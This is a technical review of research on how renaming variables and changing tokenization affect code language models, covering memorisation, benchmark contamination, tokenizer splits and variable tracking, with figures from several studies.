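| Gives a known program a new input | Model sometimes gives the old output | No pull towards the old output |

Most renaming experiments use public programs, so they cover only the first row, where the predictions agree. Distinguishing recall from idiom use matters because recalling an item inflates a benchmark score, whereas using an idiom is a skill that carries over to new code, even if it works less well when the names are strange. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) draws a related distinction for memorised text in general, between passages that occur very often in the training data and passages that a model can rebuild from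 a simple template, such as a sequence that repeats or counts upwards.

Models do sometimes recall whole items. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three other models about that benchmark's software repairs. Given a task's number and part of its description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. The cue in these cases was a task number or a phrase from the description, which renaming the variables in the code would not necessarily have removed.

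A model can also memorise something other than a fixed string of tokens. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a model, from before and after it trained on a set of real functions. They gave both versions a function's first line and the code above it, then ran the code each version wrote on about ten inputs. They counted a function as functionally memorised if the later version's code behaved like the original on at least 80% of inputs but shared little of its text, and the earlier version's code behaved differently.

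Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met this definition, depending on the model and programming language. In one example, OLMo-3-32B reproduced values that a programmer had set for particular cities, in code with a completely different layout. The later versions had also trained on plenty of other code, so some of these cases may reflect greater skill. The prompts kept the original names, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would have recalled the same logic from prompts with different names.

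There seems to be no sharp line between whole items and idioms in the training data. For Python, the functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced in behaviour but not in wording had an average of 83 differently worded near-duplicates in the training data, compared with 14 for functions it didn't reproduce. A function with dozens of variants falls somewhere between a single stored item and a general programming habit.

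### Old answers to new inputs

In their execution prediction experiment, Le and colleagues tested whether models recalled whole benchmark items. They had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed each program's correct output, and removed cases with only a few possible outputs, such as `True` and `False`. They then counted how often each model gave the old input's correct output. For example, suppose the benchmark had asked for `count_vowels("planet")`, which returns 2. A model that also answered 2 for "umbrella", which has three vowels, might be remembering the old answer.

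These are the counts for LiveCodeBench:

| Model | Original names | Look-alike strings | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We would expect this pattern if names were keys, but the numbers are very small. Llama 4 Maverick's fall from 9 to 5 could easily be chance, though GPT-4o's fall from 13 to 2 is harder to explain that way.

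Le and colleagues write that the probability of accidental matches is negligible, though they give no figure. A model that miscounts by one could well give the old answer by accident. But renaming generally made these models less accurate, which should produce more accidental matches. Accidents are therefore unlikely to explain the decline.

Whether lost recall explains the fall in accuracy is much less clear. With misleading names, GPT-4o gave almost no old answers, yet its accuracy on the original inputs was only 0.6 points lower than with the original names. With look-alike strings, it gave more old answers, but its accuracy fell by 14.2 points. Llama 4 Maverick shows the same mismatch, losing 4.7 points with misleading names and 23.8 with look-alike strings. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old answer on LiveCodeBench but still lost 7.5 points with look-alike strings. If the original scores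 had depended on recall, accuracy should have fallen most with the names that disrupted recall most.

The check can miss some recall, because a model that has memorised an answer may still detect that the input has changed. On the original inputs, a recalled answer is correct and looks the same as a calculated one. Nearly perfect scores that collapse after any small change, as GPT-5.2's did on CRUXEval, can be a sign of recall, but they don't show that the names triggered it.

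### Repairing older and newer bugs

Another way to look for memorisation is to compare programs a model has probably seen with programs it probably hasn't. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) did this with Java bugs. They gave seven models a faulty function, its documentation, a test it failed and the resulting error report. The models had to explain the cause of the bug and write a corrected function, which was accepted if it passed all the project's tests.

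The older bugs came from Defects4J, a benchmark first released in 2014. De Koning and colleagues altered each function without changing its behaviour. They replaced names with synonyms and also made structural edits, such as turning `for` loops into `while` loops. Each model had ten attempts at each version. These are the average success rates:

| Model | Bugs counted | Original code | Altered code | Fall in points |
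|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 |

(The abstract gives GPT-4o's fall as 4.1 points.)

The number of bugs differs because De Koning and colleagues counted only those that a model had fixed at least once in their original form. This exaggerates the falls. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of fixing each of a group of bugs, whether or not anyone alters the code. The bugs it fixes at least once in ten attempts will have an average success rate of 13% in those attempts. When it tries the same bugs again, the rate will drop back to 6%. This selection effect could explain almost all of StarCoder2's fall from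 13.9% to 6.1%. The effect should be much smaller for Claude and GPT-4o, which fixed most of their bugs repeatedly.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of names. De Koning and colleagues found that larger falls in performance went most consistently with a structural edit, which rewrites a chain of `else if` conditions as nested conditions. They write that renaming alone rarely harmed performance, except for Gemma 2. Yet they conclude that renaming significantly degraded Claude's performance, probably because names are cues for memorised solutions. In their analysis, renaming was significant for Claude only in combination with the nested conditions, and the combined effect was no larger than that of the nested conditions alone.

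#### Whether the newer bugs were new to the models

On newer bugs, the drops in success rate mostly disappeared. Claude's success rate rose by 0.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.8, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 8.7, a drop that was not statistically significant. These results cover only 37, 17 and 15 bugs respectively.

The newer bugs came from *GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024), a collection built from changes that programmers made to 55 projects during 2023. De Koning and colleagues describe these bugs in one place as later than the models' training data, and in another as closely matching the end of it. Neither description fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data run to November 2024 according to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, a year later than the date De Koning and colleagues use. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, according to OpenAI's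 *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), and the bugs date from January to October of that year.

So the fixes could have been in both models' training data. Most of the projects are older than the fixes. Ramos, Canelas and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?*, found that The Stack, a large public collection of training code, contained 39% to 61% of GitBug-Java's projects, depending on the version, and 80% of Defects4J's.

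The newer bugs probably appear less often in training data than the older Defects4J bugs, which people have copied and discussed for a decade. A smaller fall on the newer bugs would therefore fit the memorisation explanation. But the two sets also differ in difficulty, and the comparison uses only a few dozen bugs.

### Likelihood as a sign of familiarity

For models whose internal probabilities are available, researchers can measure familiarity more directly. They use the average negative log-likelihood, which for a text with n tokens is

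NLL = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

A low value means the model predicted the text easily. Ramos and colleagues calculated it for files from several bug benchmarks and from projects that appeared in 2024. For an older model, CodeGen-Multi 6B, the value was 0.15 on Defects4J, corresponding to a typical probability of about 86% per token. On the new Java projects it was 5.6 times as high, corresponding to about 43%. The same model also continued one Defects4J solution word for word, including its comments, so the low value here reflects memorisation.

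Code that follows common conventions is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it. New projects may also differ from old ones in style, so better predictions on old projects may not come from memorisation. *TRACER* (2026) argues more generally that methods based on likelihood or behaviour often struggle to distinguish contamination (test material in the training data) from generalisation.

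De Koning and colleagues tested whether success rates fell more on files with low values, using the four models whose probabilities they could calculate. They used rank correlation, which is 0 when two orderings are unrelated and 1 when they match perfectly. The correlations were 0.17 for Llama 3.1, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma 2 and 0.40 for StarCoder2, though the StarCoder2 result was not statistically significant. They write in the abstract that the fall "strongly correlates" with likelihood, but in the conclusion they call the correlations small and medium, which is more accurate.

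These figures also cover only the more familiar half of the bugs. Among the least familiar bugs, the falls grew again for three of the four models, and recall can't explain this. De Koning and colleagues suggest that the models' predictions for this code were uncertain, so changes to the code easily disrupted them.

Differences in difficulty could produce the correlation even in the familiar half. If familiar-looking code is also easier to repair, success rates on it start higher and have further to fall. De Koning and colleagues did find the largest falls among the bugs that each model originally fixed most often.

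Llama 3.1's result is particularly hard to explain by memorisation. Ramos and colleagues found only limited signs that the model had memorised Defects4J, since the likelihood it assigned was fairly similar across all the benchmarks. Yet it had the largest fall of the seven models, 16 points.

### Tests that require unstated names

Some methods for detecting contamination assume that memorisation explains why a model behaves differently on edited code. *SrDetection* (2026), for example, renames functions and variables, among other edits, and attributes systematic changes in a model's behaviour to memory of the original patterns. This inference holds only if the renamed task is as hard as the original and both are scored fairly. *ALIAS* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) checked both conditions.

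Bisharat and colleagues used TLA+, a language for describing how a system may behave over time, which engineers use to find design errors before building the system. A model checker explores every state that a small version of the system can reach and tests whether the required properties hold. In each of the 111 tasks, a language model received an English description of a system and had to write a TLA+ specification. The researchers replaced the names in the original specification with random ones of the same length, updated the names in the description, and used the checker to confirm that the renamed specification was still valid.

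Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 28.3% of the time on the original tasks and 18.2% of the time on the renamed tasks. GPT-5's rate fell from 9.2% to 7.0%. The usual interpretation would be that Opus 4.8 had memorised about a third of what it got right.

Most of the fall came from the scoring. A configuration file lists the names of the properties the checker should test. One task describes a barrier, a point where processes wait until all the others have arrived. Its configuration file lists `TypeOK` and `BarrierProperty`, but neither name appears in the description. A model can guess `TypeOK`, because TLA+ authors often use it. After renaming, the file lists `Octvcq` and `Bvwcdylhaazalut`, which nobody could guess, so even a perfect specification fails.

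In 78 of the 111 tasks, the configuration file required at least one name that the description didn't mention. Opus 4.8's success rate on these tasks fell from 11.3% to zero. On the other 33 tasks it fell from 68.5% to 61.2%, but with so few tasks that difference could be due to chance.

This differs from a test that still calls a function by its old name, because Bisharat and colleagues updated the names in the configuration file. The problem was that they didn't give the model the new names.

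#### Scoring by behaviour

Bisharat and colleagues then scored the same outputs by their behaviour. Their program tries to match the variables in the model's specification with those in the original, whatever their names. It then checks in both directions that the two specifications allow the same behaviour. In a test, the program accepted all 90 renamed originals and rejected all 105 versions with altered behaviour.

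The method works on 90 of the tasks. These are Opus 4.8's results on those 90:

| Scoring | Original names | Random names | Fall in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By required names | 31.8% | 21.3% | 10.4 | 4.7 to 16.9 |
| By behaviour | 38.4% | 35.3% | 3.1 | −0.9 to 7.3 |

About seven of the ten points disappeared, and the interval for the rest includes zero. GPT-5's fall went from 2.4 points to none.

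Scoring by behaviour is also imperfect, because it rejects some reasonable specifications, such as ones that use `TRUE` and `FALSE` where the original uses 1 and 0. When Bisharat and colleagues counted every output that passed either scoring method as correct, Opus 4.8's score fell by 5.1 points, with an interval from 0.4 to 10.2. Renaming may therefore have affected Opus 4.8, but probably much less than the original scoring suggested.

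They also tested recall directly by showing Opus 4.8 the first 40% of each published specification and asking it to continue. For 46 of the 111 files, it produced at least 50 consecutive tokens that matched the real text. But TLA+ files share so much standard text that it did the same for 25 of the renamed copies, which it can't have seen. The tasks with long matches lost 8.7 points under the name-based scoring and the others lost 11.1, so there was no sign that better-remembered files lost more points.

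Benchmarks outside TLA+ can also require names that the task doesn't state. OpenAI describes a SWE-bench Verified task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task, so many valid solutions fail. Of 138 tasks that OpenAI audited because its o3 model often failed them, 35.5% had tests that required specific details of this kind.

Tests that require details missing from the task description reward memory. One task requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which its description doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's history. If an experimenter renamed the parameter everywhere, the model would fail because its memory would no longer help, but it needed that memory only because the test was faulty.

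### Known exposure

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 trained on, so Bisharat and colleagues ran another experiment in which they controlled which tasks each model had trained on. They split the 111 tasks at random into two halves and fine-tuned (further trained) two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, one on the descriptions and specifications from the first half and the other on those from the second. Both copies also trained on 292 other TLA+ tasks. Each test task was therefore "seen" for one copy and "unseen" for the other. They repeated the experiment with Gemma 4 31B.

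For each task, let c be the success rate with the original names and r the success rate with random names. The fall on the unseen tasks measures the cost of new names. The fall on the seen tasks includes that cost plus whatever the model loses because renaming disrupts its memory of the task. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference-in-differences, or DiD:

DiD = average over tasks of [(c − r)_seen − (c − r)_unseen]

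Gemma's results, scored by behaviour, show how the calculation works:

| Gemma 4 31B | Original names | Random names | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 22.0% | 17.1% | 4.9 |
| Unseen tasks | 14.0% | 12.7% | 1.3 |
| Difference | 8.0 points | 4.4 points | 3.6 |

Training on a task raised Gemma's success rate by 8.0 points with the original names and 4.4 with random ones, so the DiD is 3.6 points. Someone who tested only the copy trained on the tasks would have found that random names lowered its success rate by 4.9 points, and might have attributed the whole fall to memorisation. But random names also lowered the success rate by 1.3 points on tasks that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

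Here are both models' results in points, scored by behaviour, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Gain from seeing the task | Cost of new names on unseen tasks | DiD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 7.6 (3.8 to 12.0) | 4.9 (2.0 to 8.4) | 3.3 (−0.2 to 7.3) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.0 (3.6 to 12.9) | 1.3 (−2.0 to 4.9) | 3.6 (−0.9 to 8.2) |

New names clearly lowered Qwen's score on tasks outside its fine-tuning data. Random names use more tokens, and some outputs hit the length limit, but this didn't cause the drop, which was even larger, at 9.8 points, on the 43 tasks where no output was cut off. For Gemma, the drop could be zero.

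Both DiD intervals also include zero, so the part of the fall due to memory was too small to measure with 90 tasks. It was not necessarily small compared with the effect of new names, and for Gemma the estimate is nearly three times as large.

When Bisharat and colleagues scored by required names, the difference-in-differences was 3.5 points for Qwen and 5.8 for Gemma, and both intervals excluded zero. This makes sense because a copy of the model trained on a specification has seen the names the configuration file requires. Renaming makes that knowledge useless, even if the copy has also learned how the system should behave.

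#### The effect on likelihood

When models fail most of the time, likelihood is a more sensitive measure than success rate, because it can change even when the output would fail either way. Bisharat and colleagues measured the probability each copy assigned to the original specification, given its description. With the original names, having seen the task raised Qwen's average log-likelihood by 0.34 per token, which makes a typical token about 40% more probable. With random names, the gain was 0.18, or about 20%. Renaming removed about half of the gain, and the result for Gemma was almost the same.

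Part of this loss is trivial, since a model that has learned to predict `BarrierProperty` can't predict a random string in its place. The loss on keywords, operators and other tokens that renaming leaves unchanged is more informative. Seeing the task raised Qwen's log-likelihood on these tokens by 0.31 with the original names, and renaming removed 0.07 of that gain. The tokens were identical in both versions, so the drop came from the changed names around them. This is good evidence that the model uses names to retrieve memorised sequences.

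The result is equally good evidence that the names aren't the only cues the model uses to recall what it learned. More than three quarters of the gain on the unchanged tokens remained after renaming, so the structure of the specification and the rest of the description were evidently enough for the model to recall much of it.

### What a single drop says about memorisation

When nobody knows what a model trained on, the fall after renaming is roughly a sum of three unknown quantities:

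fall = effect of the scoring + cost of new names + loss of memory

One measurement can't determine all three. For Opus 4.8, correcting the scoring removes about seven points of the 10.4-point drop. The remaining 3.1 could come entirely from the effect of new names, which lowered Qwen's score by more than that, or entirely from memory, or from chance. A drop is therefore a reason to look for memorisation, but it doesn't show how much there is. Old answers to new inputs and exact copies of unpublished details are much stronger evidence, because unfamiliar names alone wouldn't produce them.

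An unchanged score after renaming doesn't rule out memorisation either. Qwen and Gemma kept about half of their likelihood gain when names were changed, and a model that retains enough of what it memorised may score just as well as before.

The DiD also measures only one of the two kinds of memorisation, memory of particular tasks. Both copies of each model trained on the same 292 additional tasks, so both learned the habits of TLA+ authors, such as calling a property `TypeOK`. Subtracting one copy's fall from the other's cancels any reliance on those habits. If renaming hurts a model because it relies on them, that loss counts as part of the effect of new names.

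The "unseen" tasks in Bisharat and colleagues' experiment were left out of fine-tuning, but their specifications come from public repositories and may have been in the pretraining data of Qwen and Gemma. If so, the drops of 4.9 and 1.3 points on these tasks, which Bisharat and colleagues treat as free of memorisation, would partly reflect it, and the effect of new names alone would be smaller.

Pretraining could also cause stronger memorisation than the fine-tuning did. Bisharat and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original network fixed and trains a small set of additional weights, and they trained each copy on its tasks only three times. A popular file can occur many times in pretraining data. However, the fine-tuning data paired each specification with the exact description that the test later used, whereas a file from a public repository usually appears in pretraining data without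 such a description.

In a version of the experiment that imitated this, Qwen trained on the bare files. Its success rate was 2.7 points higher on files it had seen, though the interval included zero. New names lowered success on unseen tasks by 0.4 points, compared with 4.9 for the copies trained on descriptions, though the intervals overlap. The likelihood results still showed a memory that depended partly on names, with a DiD of 0.08. Bisharat and colleagues trained each model only once, with a single split of the tasks, so some of the variation between these results may come from the training runs.

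Measuring the effect of memorisation during pretraining directly would require two models trained on identical data except for the tested programs, which Meeus and colleagues consider too expensive at this scale. Their alternative is to compare versions of a model from before and after it saw the programs, which would cost less to combine with renaming. Testing both versions on original and renamed prompts would give a difference-in-differences estimate of that effect. However, the later version would also have been trained on more of other code, which could change how well it handles new names.

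## Unfamiliar tokens and keeping track of variables

Random names lowered Qwen's score by 4.9 points on the TLA+ tasks that Bisharat and colleagues had kept out of its fine-tuning data. Those names didn't suggest a wrong meaning, and the model had probably memorized little of these tasks, so the new names may simply have made the text harder to process.

That could happen in three ways. The tokenizer may break the new names into more pieces, or into rarer ones. The names may be common words that rarely occur in code like this. Or the model may have more trouble working out which earlier line each variable refers to, because the variables' names no longer help tell them apart.

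### How a tokenizer splits names

Most tokenizers have single tokens for common words and assemble everything else from pieces. The tokenizer of Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, splits names like this:

| Name | Pieces | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| `total` | `total` | 1 |
| `var1` | `var`, `1` | 2 |
| `sorted_lst` | `sorted`, `_lst` | 2 |
| `sortedLst` | `sorted`, `L`, `st` | 3 |

*TOKDRIFT* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the last two examples. The placeholder takes two tokens because this tokenizer always separates digits from letters. The vowel counter mentions its three variables seven times. Those mentions take seven tokens when the variables are named `text`, `total` and `letter`, and 14 when they are named `var0`, `var1` and `var2`.

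The split also depends on what comes just before the name. After a space, `vowels` is a single token, but directly after an opening square bracket it splits into more than one.

A name can split into more tokens without those tokens being rarer. `var1` has more tokens than `total`, but it is hardly less familiar, because `var` and `1` are both very common in code. The random identifiers that Shirafuji and colleagues gave Codex were both long and unfamiliar.

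### Changing the tokens and keeping the words

Replacing `total` with `glacier` changes the token, the meaning and any connection to memorised code at once, so if accuracy falls, nobody can tell which change was responsible. Rewriting `sorted_lst` as `sortedLst` also changes the tokens, but both spellings mean the same thing to a reader. Adding a space that Python or Java ignores is an even smaller change.

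Li, Deng and Nie tested 24 rewrites of this sort. Six changed the naming convention and 18 added spaces, for example between a full stop and the name after it. They used nine models, three each from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families, with between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters. The models fixed bugs, described code, and translated programs between Java and Python. Tests judged the output in all three tasks. (For descriptions, the model had to write the code again from its own description.)

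Among the tasks that a rewrite affected, changing the naming convention flipped the result between right and wrong in 9.26% of cases, and changing the spacing did so in 8.29%. But the flips largely cancelled out. Averaged over the nine models, no change of naming convention moved accuracy by more than 0.85 points. The most harmful spacing rule, a space after every operator, lowered accuracy on Java by 2.9 points on average and by 8.3 points for Llama 3 8B.

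Some of the changes helped. In one translation task, the tokenizer had split `.factorial` into `.factor` and `ial`, and the model called the function `comb` in one place and `combin` in another. Adding a space after the dot made `factorial` a single token, and the translation was correct.

These results make it unlikely that token splits alone cause drops of ten points or more after renaming. But they show that a model's answer to a particular task can depend on details no programmer would care about.

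#### Where the names break

Li, Deng and Nie also compared tasks in which the rewrite made identifiers break in new places with tasks in which the breaks stayed where they were. These are the shares of results that flipped after a change of naming convention:

| Model | Same breaks | New breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 8.1% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 6.6% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 6.6% | 10.8% |

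The six smaller models showed the same difference. For eight of the nine models, results also flipped more often when names gained breaks than when they lost them, though few names only lost breaks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the breaks, because a program with more or longer names is more likely to end up in the last column and may be easier to disturb for other reasons. Most of the instability was also present when the breaks didn't move.

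Rarity does not fully explain how disruptive a spacing change is. On the code-sharing website GitHub, every spaced version that the researchers could search for was less common than the usual one. A space inside empty brackets was one of the most disruptive changes, and it was about a thousandth as common as the usual version. But a space after a full stop was also among the most disruptive, even though it was 16% as common as the usual version in Java and 38% as common in Python.

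The researchers then compared the internal vectors that Qwen2.5-Coder 32B computed for the same stretch of code before and after a rewrite. The vectors were almost completely dissimilar at the input. In most cases they became much more alike in the middle layers, then diverged again at the output. So the network usually recovers from an unfamiliar split, at least in part. After a few of the spacing changes, including the space inside empty brackets, the vectors stayed dissimilar.

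#### Identical text in different pieces

Changing the naming convention can change the style of code as well as its tokens, since a name like `sorted_lst` is unusual in Java. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the same characters into different tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, point out that this, unlike rephrasing a prompt, preserves syntax, meaning and wording.

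Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, did this to entire prompts on 20 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its original performance when they split the text at random and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%. But on one code task, choosing which of four descriptions fitted a piece of code, Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 68.6% with normal tokens to 82.9% with single characters.

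Renaming splits only the names into extra tokens, so it should do very little harm to a strong model's performance. However, further splitting may do more harm when the names are already in fragments. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) found that unusual splits hurt performance more on English questions that the normal tokenizer already divided more finely.

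#### Edits that have nothing to do with names

Other changes to code can make a model's answers as unstable as renaming does. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) reports tests of two small models on a language for designing computer chips. Adding redundant parentheses turned 21.8% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's correct answers and 27.0% of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's into wrong ones, compared with 10.2% and 19.5% when names were replaced with neutral ones.

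With neutral names, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's overall accuracy rose by 9.8 points, because more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. An experimenter who counted only the latter would have concluded that renaming harmed this model. The cause is unknown, and tokenization is only one of the possibilities the researchers list.

### Common words in unlikely places

An experimenter can avoid rare tokens by picking replacement names that programmers often use, as Spiess and colleagues did. But a common name can still be very unlikely in a particular spot.

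Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in every 200 names in Python code is `path`, but only one in 20,000 loops over a piece of text uses `path` as the loop variable. A name's surprise in bits is −log₂ of its probability, so the surprise of `path` is 7.6 bits in general and 14.3 bits in that loop. If a quarter of such loops use `letter` as the loop variable, its surprise there is only 2 bits. Drawing names by frequency keeps their general surprise low but doesn't control how surprising they are in a particular loop.

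Unexpected names also make the code that follows harder to predict. This matters most in completion, where the model has to continue the text. When the whole program is in the prompt, the model only has to use the code, so assigning it a low probability isn't an error in itself. But the model was trained on few such combinations of names and code, and may handle them less reliably.

The results of Le and colleagues give this idea some support. On LiveCodeBench, medical terms lowered scores by about 9 points on average, compared with about 3 for misleading names such as `compute_max`, which are at least the kind of name found in programs. On ClassEval, misleading names lowered scores more, by about 4 points compared with about 2 for medical terms. The medical names also had suffixes such as `_fd`, which add tokens and may have contributed to the drop on LiveCodeBench.

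This idea is hard to test on its own, because a word that is out of place also has an irrelevant meaning. Either property could explain why common names from other code usually did more harm than placeholders in Li, Chen and colleagues' worked examples.

### Linking each use to its definition

To work out what `return total` returns, a model has to find the earlier lines that set and changed `total`. Language models do this with attention, which lets the network copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. The network computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each earlier token, then scores how well each key matches the query. If sⱼ is the score of token j, its share of the attention is

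weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

A large network does this many times in parallel, in units called attention heads. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how two heads in one code model appear to keep track of a variable called `current`, which starts as either an empty set or an empty string. The first head copies the vector for the name `current` onto the token that holds the starting value. To retrieve the value later, the second head uses the same vector as both query and key, so it attends to that token.

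In this mechanism the name is only a label, so any other name would work as long as the network could distinguish it from the others. *Assign and Add* (2026) reports that a small network that does arithmetic matches variable vectors in a similar way.

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, showed that a network can learn to track variables with meaningless names. They trained it to give the value of one variable in a 17-line program made of assignments such as `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q`. The answer could be up to four steps away, and other chains of assignments served as distractions. The network reached more than 99.9% accuracy.

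At first, the network guessed digits at random and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to pick a number from the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56%, and it learned to follow the chain only much later. The finished network still used the shortcut for some programs whose answer was on the first line. Zhao and Du (2026) likewise argue in *Syntax vs. Semantics* that local patterns dominate the early training signal, so networks learn these first and take longer to learn to link variables to their definitions.

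So transformers, the type of network behind these language models, don't need meaningful names to track variables. But this network was trained only on that task, and its 26 single-letter names were all familiar. A model trained on ordinary code has usually had meaningful names to help it. It also learns a separate vector for every token, so its design, unlike the one Işık and Li (2026) propose in *Names Don't Matter*, doesn't guarantee that it will treat names as interchangeable.

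#### Why look-alike names should be hardest

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found two sets of attention heads that copy earlier text, one token by token and the other as whole words, by their meaning. When they disabled the token-by-token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still copy English words. Given a short Python loop to copy, Llama 3 8B with the same kind of heads disabled wrote a one-line version that did the same thing.

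If models link variables similarly, they have two ways to connect the uses of `total` but only one for a meaningless string. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment tested copying, not tracking values.

Here is the vowel counter with look-alike names:

```python
def lIl1(lI1l):
    l1Il = 0
    for lIIl in lI1l:
        if lIIl in "aeiou":
            l1Il += 1
    return l1Il
```

Variable names made of similar-looking letters are difficult for the model because they tend to consist of the same few tokens in different orders. An attention head that matches one token at a time will match several variables, so the network has to combine several tokens to tell them apart. The visual similarity itself is irrelevant because the model's input doesn't include the shapes of the letters.

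The attention formula shows how much this could matter. If the right token scores 6 and six other tokens score 0, the right token gets about 99% of the attention. If the other six resemble it closely enough to score 4, its share falls to 55%, and nearly half of what the head copies comes from the wrong tokens.

Misleading words shouldn't cause this problem. In the `count_consonants` version, `word` and `consonant are easy to tell apart, though `consonant` and `consonants` are more alike. Placeholders such as `var1` and `var2` fall between distinct words and look-alike names, since they share one token and differ in the other. If variable tracking were the only difficulty, look-alike names would hurt performance most and distinct words least, even if the words were misleading.

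The LiveCodeBench results of Le and colleagues fit this prediction, but their ClassEval results fit it for only two of the four models. Even the LiveCodeBench results don't isolate the effect of variable tracking, because look-alike strings are also rare and probably take many tokens. The experiment didn't include strings that were equally strange but easy to tell apart.

#### When the links are not needed

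These links should matter more for some tasks than for others. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 suggest descriptive names in decompiled programs, which a tool has reconstructed from machine code. The tool can't recover most of the original names, so it uses placeholders like `param_1` and `local_10`.

Asjad's example is a function that counts vowels. A consistent renaming swaps its names around but leaves the loop intact. A second procedure, scrambling, picks a new name separately for every occurrence, so the loop counter has one name where it starts, another where the program checks it and a third where it increases. In a sample of the functions, scrambling preserved only 28% of the links between occurrences, which is about chance level.

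Scrambling made almost no difference to the names Claude suggested. On functions that Asjad had written for the experiment, so that no model could have memorised them, scrambling changed the gain in similarity to the true names by 0.001 (95% interval −0.026 to 0.026). The experiment could have missed effects smaller than 0.056. Claude's names scored 0.072 above chance on these functions, so a fairly large part of that success could have depended on the links without the experiment detecting it.

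Scrambling preserves the operations and the shape of the loop. These may suggest what a function is for, but they aren't enough to predict its output, because the scrambled program no longer computes the same thing. Trouble tracking variables should therefore hurt execution prediction more than tasks that only require knowing a function's general purpose.

### Errors that follow the new words

Above all, this explanation can't account for wrong answers that shift towards what the new names mean. A model that had only lost track of the counter in `count_consonants` would have no particular tendency to answer with the number of consonants.

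When Shen and colleagues had models choose between two descriptions, borrowed names led to far more wrong choices than placeholders did. Borrowed names are mostly real words from working code, so they should be at least as easy to tell apart as `var0` and `var1`. If the errors came from losing track of variables, placeholders should have caused more of them. An unlikely combination of words and code could make the models less accurate, but it would not explain why they favour the program that the names came from.

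Their swap of the names `mean` and `mean_absolute_deviation` misled GPT-3.5-turbo. This test better isolates the effect of misleading names, because the swap introduced no rarer tokens and made the variables no harder to tell apart.

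## Tests that change the meaning and keep the wording

Renaming experiments cover only half of the comparison between form and meaning, which also needs edits that change a program's behaviour but keep its words.

One such edit adds `not` before `in "aeiou"` in the vowel counter. This changes the correct answer for "planet" from 2 to 4, but a model that follows form should still answer 2.

But the edit also makes the name `count_vowels` inaccurate. A model that answers 2 may have detected the `not` and still relied on the name. If both versions used placeholder names, the answer could depend only on the code.

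### Swapping two built-in functions

Miceli-Barone and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023. They collected 1,000 Python functions from public projects, each with a description and at least two of Python's built-in functions. Examples are `len`, which measures length, and `print`, which displays a value. Above each function they added a line that exchanged two of them:

```python
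len, print = print, len
```

After this line, code that should display the length of `x` has to read `len(print(x))`. The usual `print(len(x))` now fails with an error.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave the models the swap, the function's first line and its description, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to two possible bodies. The first was the original text, which the swap had made wrong, and the second exchanged the two names throughout, which made it correct. The correct body is a consistent renaming of the original, so a model could favour the right behaviour only by assigning a higher probability to the less familiar wording.

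Every model ranked the wrong body above the right one every time, while guessing would have been right half the time. The models came from six families, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, Meta's OPT and Salesforce's CodeGen. In GPT-3, its successor InstructGPT, and OPT, the larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly. The correlation between model size and error (both on a logarithmic scale) was at least 0.94 in all three. CodeGen changed little with size. Codex improved with size, but it came in only two sizes.

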